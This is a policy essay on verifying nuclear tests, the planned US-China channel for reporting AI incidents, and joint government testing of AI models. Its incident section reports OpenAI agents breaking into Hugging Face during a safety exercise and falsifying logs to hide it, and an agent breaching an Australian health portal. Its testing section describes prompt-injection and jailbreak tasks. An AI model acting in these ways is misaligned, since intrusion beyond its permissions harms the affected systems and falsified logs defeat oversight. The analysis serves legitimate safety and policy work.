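President Reagan preferred to measure the yield of nuclear tests with a method called CORRTEX. Technicians lower an electrical cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable from the near end as it spreads, and technicians calculate the yield from how fast the cable shortens. The administration claimed accuracy to within a factor of 1.3 for tests above 50 kilotons in familiar kinds of rock. But an error of one metre in the distance to the bomb could shift the estimate by about 50 kilotons. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded in 1988 that well-calibrated seismic methods would be about as accurate. CORRTEX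 also works only if the host country announces its test and lets the other side drill, so it cannot measure secret tests.

The Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* describes how weapons scientists from both countries met in Geneva in 1987 to settle the dispute and helped diplomats plan a shared experiment. The United States exploded a bomb in Nevada on 17 August 1988, and the Soviet Union did the same at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, on 14 September. Each side brought its own equipment to the other's site and measured the yield there.

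CORRTEX measured the American explosion in Nevada at 155 to 163 kilotons, above the legal limit, which was awkward for Washington. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that distant Soviet seismic stations had measured 140 kilotons, the planned figure. With an uncertainty factor of 1.3, the CORRTEX reading was compatible with a legal test. The State Department said that the explosion had conformed to the treaty, although the American government had made less allowance for uncertainty in readings of Soviet tests.

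Sykes and Ekstrom, in *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, combined two seismic estimates of the Soviet explosion in Kazakhstan and got a yield of 113 kilotons, very close to the on-site measurements. They concluded that the result supported earlier findings that the Soviet Union had complied with the treaty. In a White House statement kept by the Reagan Library (1988), the administration said instead that the experiments had shown CORRTEX to be effective and unintrusive, and that the Soviet Union should now accept its routine use.

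The two governments finished new verification rules, and on 25 September 1990 the Senate unanimously consented to ratification. The experiment also introduced the two countries' weapons scientists to one another. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, later said this personal contact was the main result, more important than any measuring technique. Anniversary remarks tend to be generous, but the American and Russian laboratories did go on to work together for years.

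Secrecy and export rules had already held back a simpler solution. In 1979 the United States proposed putting an American seismic station in the Russian city of Obninsk, and the Soviets accepted a few months later. By then the Soviet Union had intervened in Afghanistan, and Washington decided that its new controls on technology transfer ruled out supplying the equipment. Washington later refused to publish the yields of five past Soviet tests, although Moscow had supplied them and agreed to their publication.

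### How well the comparison fits AI

The most obvious difference is who owns the technology. Kennedy's government owned its nuclear weapons and controlled what anyone could say about their locks, so a few officials could decide to share the idea. Private companies own most American AI safety methods. The government can urge a company to disclose a method, but it may not know the method exists. Companies can also publish methods on their own initiative, which bomb designers could not do, and much AI safety knowledge has already reached China this way.

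A safety device is easiest to share when engineers can separate it from the dangerous capability. An early permissive action link (PAL) did not increase a bomb's yield or improve a missile's accuracy. Content filters and other safeguards outside an AI model are similarly separate, but training methods such as reinforcement learning from human feedback are not. RAND, which applies the PAL precedent directly to China, suggests that it may be safer to avoid technical cooperation and concentrate on risk management protocols or incident reporting. That is a sensible default, but it would have ruled out the PAL disclosure itself, which was technical and had almost no downside. It would be better to decide device by device.

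Ding's distinction between simple and complex technology carries over fairly well to AI safety. A developer can learn from one sentence that it should remove bioweapon protocols from its training data, even if building a good filter takes more work. But some alignment training depends on long experience with a particular model and on many small choices that engineers never write down. An American company might have to send people to teach that to a Chinese laboratory, and its staff would see and reveal much else while there.

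AI methods also go out of date much faster. A lock could protect the same weapon for many years, whereas a defence against jailbreaks may fail on the next model or against the next trick. A state therefore gives up less by sharing an old secret, but the secret is also less useful to its rival. Rapid ageing is a bigger problem for agreements. The Senate took 14 years to approve the test limit, while both sides went on testing more or less as before and better missile accuracy made large warheads less important. An AI standard that took even two years to negotiate could easily describe models that nobody uses any more.

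Whether a rival adopts a safety measure depends largely on whom the measure protects. Soviet leaders wanted to control their own officers, and the Chinese asked for locks unprompted. But Hecker's Chinese colleagues at first told him that nuclear terrorism was not a problem in China, and changing their minds took several visits and workshops. An AI company will readily adopt a measure that stops thieves or its own staff from taking its models. It has less reason to pay for a safeguard that annoys customers and mainly protects people abroad. If the model is open-weight, users can also remove the safeguard.

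The AI measure closest to an early PAL is probably a requirement that two authorised people approve any copying of a model's weights. Like a PAL, it prevents unauthorised use without making the protected object more powerful. The idea is easy to grasp, and an American could explain it without revealing how a particular company stores its keys. It should remain useful for several generations of models, and Chinese companies with closed models would want it for their own benefit. Unlike a PAL, which stays on a stolen bomb, this control does nothing to a stolen copy of the model because it operates only on the company's computers.

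Training an AI agent to stay within the limits of its task for hours at a time is a very different kind of safety measure from a lock on a nuclear weapon. A rival would certainly adopt it, but partly because, like other training in following instructions, it makes the model more useful. An American official who shared it would therefore be giving away something much closer to the bomb than to the lock. Passing on the method would also take real expertise, and it might need redoing for each new model.

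The Joint Verification Experiment has a looser counterpart in AI. In the nuclear case, both sides wanted to measure one physical quantity, and they could calibrate their instruments on explosions whose yield the host already knew. AI tests have no such reference value, because even the developer doesn't know everything its model can do. But two governments could run their separate tests on the same harmless model and see whether the results agree before either accuses the other of breaking a rule.

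## The United States-China channel for reporting AI incidents

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up an official channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. It is their most practical joint step on AI safety, but they have published almost nothing about how it would work. Researchers have proposed designs based mostly on Cold War hotlines and on the talks that help American and Chinese warships avoid collisions.

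### From Geneva to Washington

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to official talks on AI at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in November 2023, and their officials met in Geneva in May 2024. Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, warned that diplomats would have to agree on practical measures quickly for the meetings to be more than talk. The Geneva meeting produced none, but in Lima in November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

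The subject came up again in May 2026, when President Trump visited Beijing. Karson and Koh's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* collects officials' statements after the visit, which don't quite match. China's foreign ministry announced an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, while Trump spoke of "guardrails". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent promised talks, probably within four to eight weeks, on a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors.

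Karson and Koh, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, believe both governments have become more worried about AI. They attribute the change in Washington to Mythos, a powerful model that Anthropic released only to a limited group. In China, Xi has repeatedly called for risk warning and emergency response systems, and the 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics.

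The talks took longer to arrange than Bessent had suggested. By July the two sides were planning to meet in September, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, expected the talks to begin with defining basic terms, such as "frontier model".

Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng chaired the September meeting, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from Taiwan's United Daily News (聯合新聞網). On 20 September Bessent proposed that either side should be able to promptly warn the other about a serious incident involving its models. Because the meeting was part of a round of trade negotiations, China's commerce ministry called it the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue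 on AI* (2026).

One advantage of holding AI safety talks inside trade negotiations is that Bessent and He are senior enough to get decisions from their presidents. But trade negotiators are used to asking for something in return. Karson and Koh say a key American concern is that China might demand concessions for taking part in a channel, as it has with earlier bilateral mechanisms. They reply that if both governments fear the same incidents, neither gains by making its participation conditional on concessions. That is plausible as long as the fear is roughly equal, but less so if one side thinks its own models are much safer than the other's.

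### The two official texts

Xi visited the United States from 23 to 25 September, and both governments then published lists of what the presidents had agreed. The American list is the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reproduces its passage on AI word for word. Xinhua published the Chinese list in English as *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

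| Subject | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | "established the U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "agree on the establishment of the China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | "agreed to establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "agree to establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

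The wording of the two versions is so similar that the two sides probably negotiated it. In both, the channel has yet to be set up, and neither gives a date.

According to the White House, the presidents agreed to use the term "super intelligence", which Trump prefers because he thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake. China's list omits this agreement and keeps "AI". The difference could matter later if "super intelligence" is taken to mean more than a new label for AI. Most researchers use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than any human, and no such system exists. An official who wanted to avoid reporting an embarrassing accident could therefore argue that an ordinary model had caused it and that the channel didn't cover it. The two governments could rule out that argument by defining the term in writing.

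According to China's list, the two militaries will also conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. Incidents involving military AI may therefore be reported through a separate channel.

Beijing also seems to want more from the dialogue than warnings. Xi told Trump that the two countries should draw on each other's strengths in AI and not guard against each other, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Respect, fairness, reciprocity’*. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* notes that Trump has made clear he does not want to share the American lead, and the analysts VOA interviewed expected no technological cooperation. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the modest September result might be close to the most that relations allow.

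### What happened in November

Trump and Xi met again for an hour on 19 November, at the APEC summit in Shenzhen, three days after the United States tightened its rules on Chinese access to advanced chips abroad. Xi called for closer coordination against the safety risks of AI and said that AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Back in Washington the next day, Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". He did not say what these would contain or when negotiations would start, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

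Bessent was more specific, telling CNBC that the presidents had agreed on human involvement in military decisions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). However, he described the agreement in two ways. He first said humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that no "major military operation" should start without a human. The first version would cover a drone choosing a single target, while the second might let machines make every later choice once a general had approved the operation.

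Xi's remarks, as Global Times reports them, contain the general principle of human control but nothing about military decisions. Without a joint text, nobody outside the two governments can tell which version they accepted. Compliance would also be hard to check, because a strike that an officer approved looks the same from outside as one that no officer saw.

The United Daily News reported that the two governments had set a round of AI talks for the 27th, separate from the Shenzhen summit, and that their teams had been working out the agenda and participants. Earlier, in September, the Korea Times had suggested that the summit might be the "next exchange" on AI. It is unclear whether the separate round took place or what it settled. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

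### The parts of a working channel

For the channel to work, officials in both countries need procedures as well as a telephone number. An official who learns that an AI agent has broken into a hospital's computer network has to know whether the incident is reportable, how soon to report it, what to include and whom to send the report to. The official who receives the report has to know what to do with it.

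| Part | What the two sides must settle | What they had made public by mid-November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Which events are AI incidents | Only the word "incidents" |
| Threshold | How much harm, or risk of harm, makes a warning necessary | No figure or test; Bessent spoke of "serious" incidents |
| Deadline | How many hours a government has, and when the clock starts | No time limit, only Bessent's wish for prompt warnings |
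| Message fields | Which facts a warning contains, such as the time, the systems affected and whether the AI is still running | Nothing |
| Named contacts | Who sends a warning and who answers at any hour | The leaders of the dialogue, but not the staff of the channel |
| Next steps | Whether the receiver must reply, may ask questions, or must keep the warning secret | Nothing |

EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found the same gaps in staffing and follow-up ten days before the planned round. The governments may have settled more in private, and some details, such as the duty officer's telephone number, should stay private. But AI companies will usually be the first to learn of an incident, so they at least need to know the definition and the threshold to tell what they should report.

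The threshold for reporting an incident is probably the hardest part to agree on. A low threshold would produce so many trivial notices that each side would stop reading them, while a high one would leave the channel unused for years and its staff without practice when an emergency comes. One solution is to have two levels, with urgent warnings for grave incidents and a monthly exchange of reports on lesser ones.

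Message fields should be easier to agree on, because much of the work is already done. Karson and Koh suggest drawing on the OECD's common reporting framework for AI incidents, a public incident database, and a classification of AI harms from Georgetown University. The World Internet Conference, based in Beijing, has also proposed common reporting fields.

### Designs on offer

Ruhl, who manages a fund for reducing catastrophic risks, made his proposal shortly after the Geneva talks. He started from the hotline that Washington and Moscow created in 1963. During the Cuban missile crisis the year before, the Soviet ambassador had depended on a telegraph company's messenger to collect his reports to Moscow. The hotline gave the leaders a faster way to reach each other, which they used in several later crises, including the Six-Day War.

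A second agreement, in 1971, covered accidents with nuclear weapons and advance notice of certain missile launches. Ruhl wanted an AI version of both agreements. The two countries would either open a dedicated line or agree to discuss AI incidents on existing lines, and the arrangement would cover civilian and military systems. In his example, an American drone loses contact with its swarm in the South China Sea, and the American military could tell the Chinese that nobody had ordered the drone's actions.

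Ruhl also suggested that each country could announce large AI training runs in advance, as the 1971 agreement required for missile launches. This is the weakest part of the proposal. Warning of a missile launch prevents a dangerous mistake because the launch is visible and lasts minutes, but a training run lasts months and threatens nobody while it is under way. Announcing one would also reveal a company's plans to competitors. Ruhl noted that American companies already had to report such runs to their own government, but in January 2025 Trump revoked the order that required this.

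Karson and Koh propose a narrower, voluntary channel that would carry only technical facts about incidents. It would leave out disputes about blame, intelligence and AI policy in general. They define an incident as a sudden event in which an AI system malfunctions, falls into the wrong hands or behaves unexpectedly, and so endangers life or property seriously enough to need an urgent, large-scale response. This definition excludes a model that slowly gets worse. It also excludes an attack that one side attributes to the other's government, which they would leave to other channels.

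They recommend civilian hosts, because military contacts are more likely to break down in a political dispute. The State Department could lead on the American side, with technical help from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American AI safety institute. The State Department already runs a centre that exchanges nuclear notifications, and CAISI has testing agreements with the main American developers. China's foreign ministry could work with the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates AI models and has the expertise the ministry lacks. None of these four bodies led the September talks, so diplomats would have to move the channel out of the trade negotiations or bring the technical agencies into those negotiations.

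Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, also from IAPS, recommends the third and broadest design. A standing body would develop shared definitions, exchange information on risks and domestic rules, set up procedures for the two countries to notify each other of incidents, and review incidents afterwards. Appointed representatives would run a coordinating group, and subgroups on military and civilian matters would bring in technical officials, cybersecurity specialists and people from industry. The body would start in phases.

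The proposed channel is modeled on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which American and Chinese officers meet to discuss close encounters between their ships and aircraft. Its proponents argue that the agreement has lasted because the meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides find it useful. The proposed body would have four functions and several subgroups, so its scope may be less narrow.

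The two IAPS designs are more compatible with each other than either is with Ruhl's. The channel that Karson and Koh describe is essentially the third function of the larger body. It could start before the rest of that body existed, but it would need a shared definition, which is the larger body's first task. The November agenda could reasonably have contained only the definition and the channel. A leaders' hotline would still be useful for the gravest cases. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution told VOA that an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both presidents, and neither a regulator nor a trade official could handle that alone.

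Analysts also disagree about what should set off a warning. Kyle Chan, also of Brookings, expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo would expect a much lower threshold, with a notice when an autonomous agent gains unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country.

### Testing the designs on the Hugging Face break-in

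The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face shows why these choices matter. OpenAI agents got in during a safety exercise and tried to hide what they had done by falsifying logs. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. On 20 July OpenAI found that its agents had probably been responsible and moved to contain them.

Triolo's trigger would have required the United States to report the break-in, since autonomous agents had gained unauthorised access to an American platform. Chan's probably would not have, unless someone found serious economic damage. It is unclear whether the incident meets Karson and Koh's definition, because it endangered property but officials could disagree about whether it called for a large-scale response.

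The United States might also have called the incident a domestic matter, because one American company's agents had attacked another American company. But Chinese developers publish models on Hugging Face and Chinese engineers download from it, so the Chinese government would have wanted to know whether the agents had tampered with any files or gone anywhere else. A reasonable rule would therefore have covered the incident, even if the damage turned out to be small.

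OpenAI would have had to make the first report, to the US government. Hugging Face could report that it had been attacked, but it took OpenAI to establish that the attackers were OpenAI's agents. Under the arrangement Karson and Koh prefer, CAISI would then have assessed the facts and the State Department would have notified Beijing.

The day depends on when the clock starts. Suppose the two countries had agreed on a deadline of 24 hours:

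| The clock starts when | Notice due | What Washington could have said |
|---|---|---|
| The attack begins (11 July) | 12 July | Probably nothing, as the attack was still going on and nobody had disclosed it |
| The victim discloses the attack (16 July) | 17 July | That someone had broken into Hugging Face, which was already public |
| The developer identifies its agents (20 July) | 21 July | That an American company's agents had probably done it, and what the company was doing to contain them |

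The first useful warning would thus have reached Beijing around 21 July, ten days after the attack began. An agreement could shorten this delay by asking for a first notice as soon as a developer suspects its own system is responsible, and a second when it has confirmed the cause. Some first notices would be false alarms, but a government can easily withdraw one. The rule would not have helped before OpenAI suspected anything, and falsified logs delay that suspicion.

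A second case was more clearly international. VOA reports that Australia later said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The channel would not have covered this incident, because it is only for the United States and China. But if the portal had been Chinese, officials in Beijing would have found an American system inside a government database of health records. They would have suspected espionage, and each day without an explanation from Washington would have made the suspicion harder to remove. An incident like this makes a better case for the channel than the break-in at Hugging Face, even though it involved far fewer agents.

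### Would anyone answer?

American officials have good reason to doubt that China would answer a call. Chinese officials did not answer the Beijing-Washington hotline after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, or after an American and a Chinese military aircraft collided near Hainan in 2001. According to Karson and Koh, China also left the Defense Telephone Link, a military line that has existed since 2008, unused when Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022, and again when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in 2023. Even in calm times, callers on that line have to give 48 hours' notice.

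The maritime talks that Godek and Elmgren take as their model also failed once, for about 20 months. China suspended them in August 2022 over the Pelosi visit, and they resumed in April 2024, according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*. They have since taken place twice a year. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reports that officers met in Shanghai in the week of the Shenzhen summit, and that a separate group on crisis communication had met in Washington at the start of November.

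The public record may somewhat understate how useful hotlines are. Ruhl points out that most crisis communications are classified, so successes can stay hidden. The military line reportedly helped in 2020, when American officials learned that China feared a surprise attack before the presidential election and General Mark Milley assured his Chinese counterpart that none was coming. Ruhl also argues that China's habit of ignoring calls is a reason to work harder to build a shared practice of answering them, though this argument gives no grounds for expecting success.

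Karson and Koh's more practical reply is to use the channel all the time. Technical staff who exchange routine messages every few weeks will know each other, and neither side will have to make a political decision to answer. Karson and Koh's preference for civilian agencies serves the same purpose. Written notices would also help, because they arrive even if nobody is there to pick up a telephone. The 1963 hotline was a teleprinter link. None of this would guarantee a reply during a crisis over Taiwan, when an AI incident would be most dangerous, but a government that didn't reply to a warning it received would still have the information.

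### Would anyone believe the warning?

A government could launch a cyberattack and then report that an AI agent had escaped, hoping the victim would delay retaliation while the two sides discussed the supposed accident. It is just as worrying that a victim might mistake an honest warning for a cover story. There is already plenty of suspicion. When Bessent announced the agreement on military decisions, he also complained that people were using "dangerous" Chinese models in cyberattacks.

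A false warning would be a poor way to hide an attack, however. The victim would learn from it that an intrusion was under way and where it came from, which most attackers try to conceal. The sender would also have to answer technical questions afterwards. If it claimed that an agent had escaped from a test, the victim could ask for the time of the escape and the addresses the agent had used, and compare them with its own records. These questions would fit naturally into the post-incident review that Godek and Elmgren propose. A skilled government could forge the evidence, but it would have to work quickly and keep the details consistent.

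Karson and Koh try to avoid the problem by excluding attacks attributed to a state. Sisson draws a similar line between accidents during AI research and deliberate attacks. The distinction is sound in principle but comes too late to guide the first message, because the victim often can't tell an accident from an attack in the first hours. It would be better to let the sender report what its system is doing without requiring either side to accept an explanation. The receiver could then use the facts to protect its networks and decide later who is to blame.

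### What would a warning give away?

A warning could also reveal information an adversary could use, such as the existence of a company's unreleased model, the way its safeguards failed, or a security flaw in an American network. Triolo told VOA that the channel could remain useful during tension, but that whether it lasts would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

Most of the danger in sharing comes from explaining the cause of an incident, which the receiver rarely needs to know at first. To protect a hospital in Shanghai, Chinese engineers would need to know what the agents were doing, which addresses they were using and how to block them, but not the model's name or how it was trained. In the Hugging Face case, Washington could have withheld details of the flaw that let the agents in until engineers had fixed it. Even a bare warning would reveal that a developer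 had lost control of something, but an agent's attacks on foreign systems would probably reveal that anyway.

Voluntary reporting further protects a government by letting it stay silent when a warning would do it too much harm. This makes the channel easier to accept but less valuable, because neither side could be sure that silence meant there had been no incident.

### Governments that learn from companies

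A government that wants to warn the other may not know about an incident, because it depends on the developer to report it, and the developer may investigate quietly first for fear of lawsuits and bad publicity. Triolo says that both governments would need domestic systems that require large AI companies to report serious incidents before they could agree on a threshold for notifying each other.

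Karson and Koh accept that domestic reporting is underdeveloped in both countries, but they would begin work on the channel anyway. They argue that AI risks are growing quickly, that negotiations take time, and that mature reporting systems could take too long to develop. The argument is sound for the negotiations, because officials can agree on definitions and contacts while legislators write the domestic rules. A shared definition might also help the legislators.

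Announcing that the channel was working before companies had to report to it would be risky. Chinese officials who expected Washington to warn them of serious accidents might take its silence as proof that a strange intrusion was deliberate. That conclusion would have been wrong for at least nine days in July 2026, because OpenAI could not have told the American government about its agents' role until it had identified them as its own.

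## Joint testing of AI models by government institutes

In a joint test, government institutes from several countries test the same AI model and compare their results. Most of these institutes are AI safety institutes, and a network of them has published three joint tests since 2024. The United States took part in one of the three tests, and China did not take part in any. Separately, the American institute has tested Chinese models without needing their developers' permission.

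### How two institutes get different scores

The institutes first choose a model that all of them can run, usually an open-weight one. They agree on the tasks, the prompt (the instructions that go with each task) and a scoring rule. If they are testing an agent, a model that uses tools to carry out a job by itself, they must also agree on the tools and on how long it may work. Each institute then runs the test, and together they look for the causes of any differences in their results.

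Many of the differences come from seemingly trivial details. Suppose two institutes give a model the same 100 arithmetic problems. Institute A sets no limit on the length of answers and accepts the right number in any format. Institute B cuts off long answers, and its scoring program accepts only a number that follows the word "Answer".

| | Institute A | Institute B |
|---|---|---|
| Problems the model can solve | 96 | 96 |
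| Solutions cut off before the final number | 0 | 4 |
| Correct numbers that the program misses | 0 | 3 |
| Published score | 96 | 89 |

*Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, describes the first joint exercise. In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta that is now long out of date. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Britain's score was 94.8 percent and America's 96.4, but Singapore's was only 89.9. The three teams shared their code, read the model's answers together, and found that they had set different length limits and that their programs picked out the final answers differently. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2.

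Other differences came from deliberate choices, so debugging couldn't remove them. On SQuAD 2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer, Britain's score was 73.3, Singapore's 77.5 and America's 82.7. The Americans had told the model to reason before answering and had spent more time refining their instructions. The measure was the F1 score, which combines precision *P*, the share of words in the model's answer that match the reference answer, with recall *R*, the share of words in the reference answer that the model gives:

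F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

If the reference answer is "1066" and the model writes "It happened in 1066", *P* is 1/4 and *R* is 1, so F1 is 0.4 even though the answer is right. A tester who tells the model to be brief can raise its score without improving its understanding.

None of the three SQuAD scores is the true one. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes suggested reporting the range of results from different prompts and writing down the method before testing. This is good advice for allies, and even more useful for rivals, who would be quicker to suspect cheating. But the three institutes found the cause of Singapore's low maths score only by showing each other their code and logs. This did them no harm because the maths problems were public. Two rivals with secret tests would have to choose between explaining a disagreement and keeping the test secret.

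### From school maths to agents

The network now has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

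| Published | Models | Tasks | Languages | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | Maths, reading, multilingual questions | 14 | United States, Britain, Singapore |
| February 2025 | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 | Harmful requests and jailbreaks | 10 | All members except the United States |
| July 2025 | Four agents, which the institutes did not name | Fraud, data leaks, hacking | 9 | All members except the United States |

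These models are all old, so the scores matter less than what the institutes learned about testing. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), the full account of the February 2025 exercise, reports that the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts from English. Human reviewers found 85.1 percent of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7 percent of the other's. Safeguards were usually a little weaker in other languages than in English, and weakest against jailbreaks. On privacy, however, the English answers were worse than those in several other languages.

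In one common failure, a model warned the user and then helped anyway. The institutes had another AI model score the answers, and it often passed these because of the warning. Its scores differed from the human reviewers' on 10.6 percent of the Mandarin answers and 18.9 percent of the Japanese ones.

Even human reviewers could not apply one standard in every country. One prompt tested whether a model would help users violate the copyright on T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but the Canadian reviewers pointed out that the poem's copyright had expired in Canada in 2016. American and Chinese reviewers would probably have this problem more often, since their countries differ more over what is private or illegal.

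The July 2025 exercise, which accompanied a network meeting in Vancouver, tested agents. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the results. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks. In some of its tasks, the user openly asked the agent to commit a crime. In others, the user asked for something harmless, but a file or website contained a hidden instruction to send money or private data to a stranger. Some requests were also vague, such as one to email a person who shared a name with someone else. The tools were simulated, so nobody could be harmed.

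One agent behaved safely on about 46 percent of tasks on average and the other on about 23 percent. Many of the differences between languages could be due to chance, because each language had only 156 tasks and the institutes ran each test once. By the usual formula for sampling error, a score of 46 percent on 156 tasks has a margin of about eight points either way. The AI models that scored the agents were less reliable than in the earlier exercise. Depending on the language, one model's scores differed from human reviewers' scores on 15 to 36 percent of tasks, and the other's differed on 23 to 41 percent.

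An agent can also look safe because it is not competent enough to follow a harmful instruction. Both agents resisted hidden instructions better in Farsi than in English, but the Canadian reviewers thought this was because the agents were worse at following Farsi instructions in general. They expected the agents to become less safe in Farsi as they became more capable. A government that looked only at the pass rate would miss this risk and conclude that the agents were safer in Farsi.

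Britain led the hacking tests, in which it, the European Union and Australia gave two agents ten attempts at each of 119 public puzzles from the Cybench and Intercode collections. Each agent solved about half the Intercode puzzles on some attempts but not others, so a single attempt would have been a poor guide to its ability. Doubling the amount of text an agent could produce hardly helped. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes output more random, clearly worsened one agent's performance. Seah and colleagues identify that agent as Model E in their detailed results but as Model F in their summary of findings, so a tester who relied on the summary would adjust the wrong model.

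Some failures were the testers' fault. The instructions for one puzzle named a file "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", which ruined four of one agent's ten attempts. On the Intercode puzzles, faults in the test environment appeared in 13 percent of one agent's failures and 40 percent of the other's. The agents could still have solved these puzzles in other ways, but the faults may have made them look weaker than they were. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher who also worked on the study by Bucknall and colleagues, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that widening a test from a model to a system, and then to several agents, adds many more sources of variation.

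In 2026 the network moved from running exercises to writing guidance. By February its members had agreed on principles such as reproducibility and transparency but were still discussing what information testers should share, according to MLex's *Global AI safety institutes share consensus and questions on AI evaluations* (2026). They completed their first guidance document in time for a July meeting in Seoul. The document covers how to choose tests, record settings, score answers and bring out a model's best performance, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). More guidance will follow, especially on agents, but UK AISI mentions no fourth exercise.

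### Access before release

The American and British institutes have worked together more closely than the network as a whole. In December 2024 they published the results of tests they had run on OpenAI's o1 before its release. The tests covered its abilities in hacking, biology and software development, which the network's pilot exercise had avoided.

The institutes needed OpenAI's permission to test o1 because it was a closed model. The two governments also had to trust each other with early information about what an American company's model could do. An American and a Chinese institute would lack that trust. OpenAI would be unlikely to let a Chinese government laboratory examine an unreleased model, and the US government would probably block the company from doing so.

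### Whom would Washington invite?

No published test appears to have included both an American and a Chinese government institute. China does not belong to the network. The United States does, but its institute contributed only software for the hacking tests and did not take part in the last two exercises. The institute was called the US AI Safety Institute in 2024 and then CAISI. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

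China has several possible counterparts. In February 2025, a group of Chinese universities and laboratories formed the China AI Safety and Development Association, largely to represent China in dealings with foreign institutes. It is a coalition, so one of its members would probably have to do the testing. The Shanghai AI Lab has the experience, having tested models for signs of deception. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) is a research body under the industry ministry, much as CAISI is part of the US Department of Commerce. Beijing also has its own Institute of AI Safety and Governance, led by Yi Zeng, who was earlier China's nominee on the *International AI Safety Report*.

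Zeng co-led the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge. It appeared in November, and CAICT, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei and Tencent contributed to it, but no American AI developer did. It recommends that countries coordinate their safety tests to produce "comparable, interpretable and reviewable evidence". The network has a similar aim. The text does not represent any country's position, so the recommendation commits nobody, but it suggests that Chinese testers would be interested in coordinating if asked.

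### Testing a rival's model without asking

CAISI did not need DeepSeek's cooperation to test its models, because DeepSeek publishes the weights. A tester who runs a model on their own computers can keep the questions secret from its developer. They can also repeat the test a year later on the same model, or remove its safeguards to see what a criminal could do with it. However, a company's own app may have filters that the downloaded model lacks, so a bad test result may not apply to people who use the app.

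In 2025 CAISI concluded that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. In April 2026 it tested a newer model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, on nine sets of tasks. CAISI (2026) found V4 the most capable Chinese model it had tested but put it about eight months behind the best American models. DeepSeek's own figures suggested a gap of about two months. A selection of CAISI's scores, in percent, shows where the difference comes from:

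| Tasks | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 90 | 91 | 96 |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (maths) | 97 | 92 | 100 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 74 | 79 | 81 |
| PortBench (software, not public) | 44 | 60 | 78 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning, not public) | 46 | 63 | 79 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 32 | 46 | 71 |

V4 is close to Opus 4.6 on the top three rows, and beats it at maths, but is far behind on the other three. V4 may have learned from questions like those in the well-known public tests, or it may really be weaker at abstract reasoning and long practical tasks. CAISI's results cannot fully separate these explanations, because the private tests also measure different skills. The hacking score is less certain than the others because CAISI estimated it from part of the test.

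To turn the scores into a single ranking, CAISI treated the models like students in an exam. It gave each model an ability *θ* and each task a difficulty *δ*, and assumed that the chance of success depends on the difference between them:

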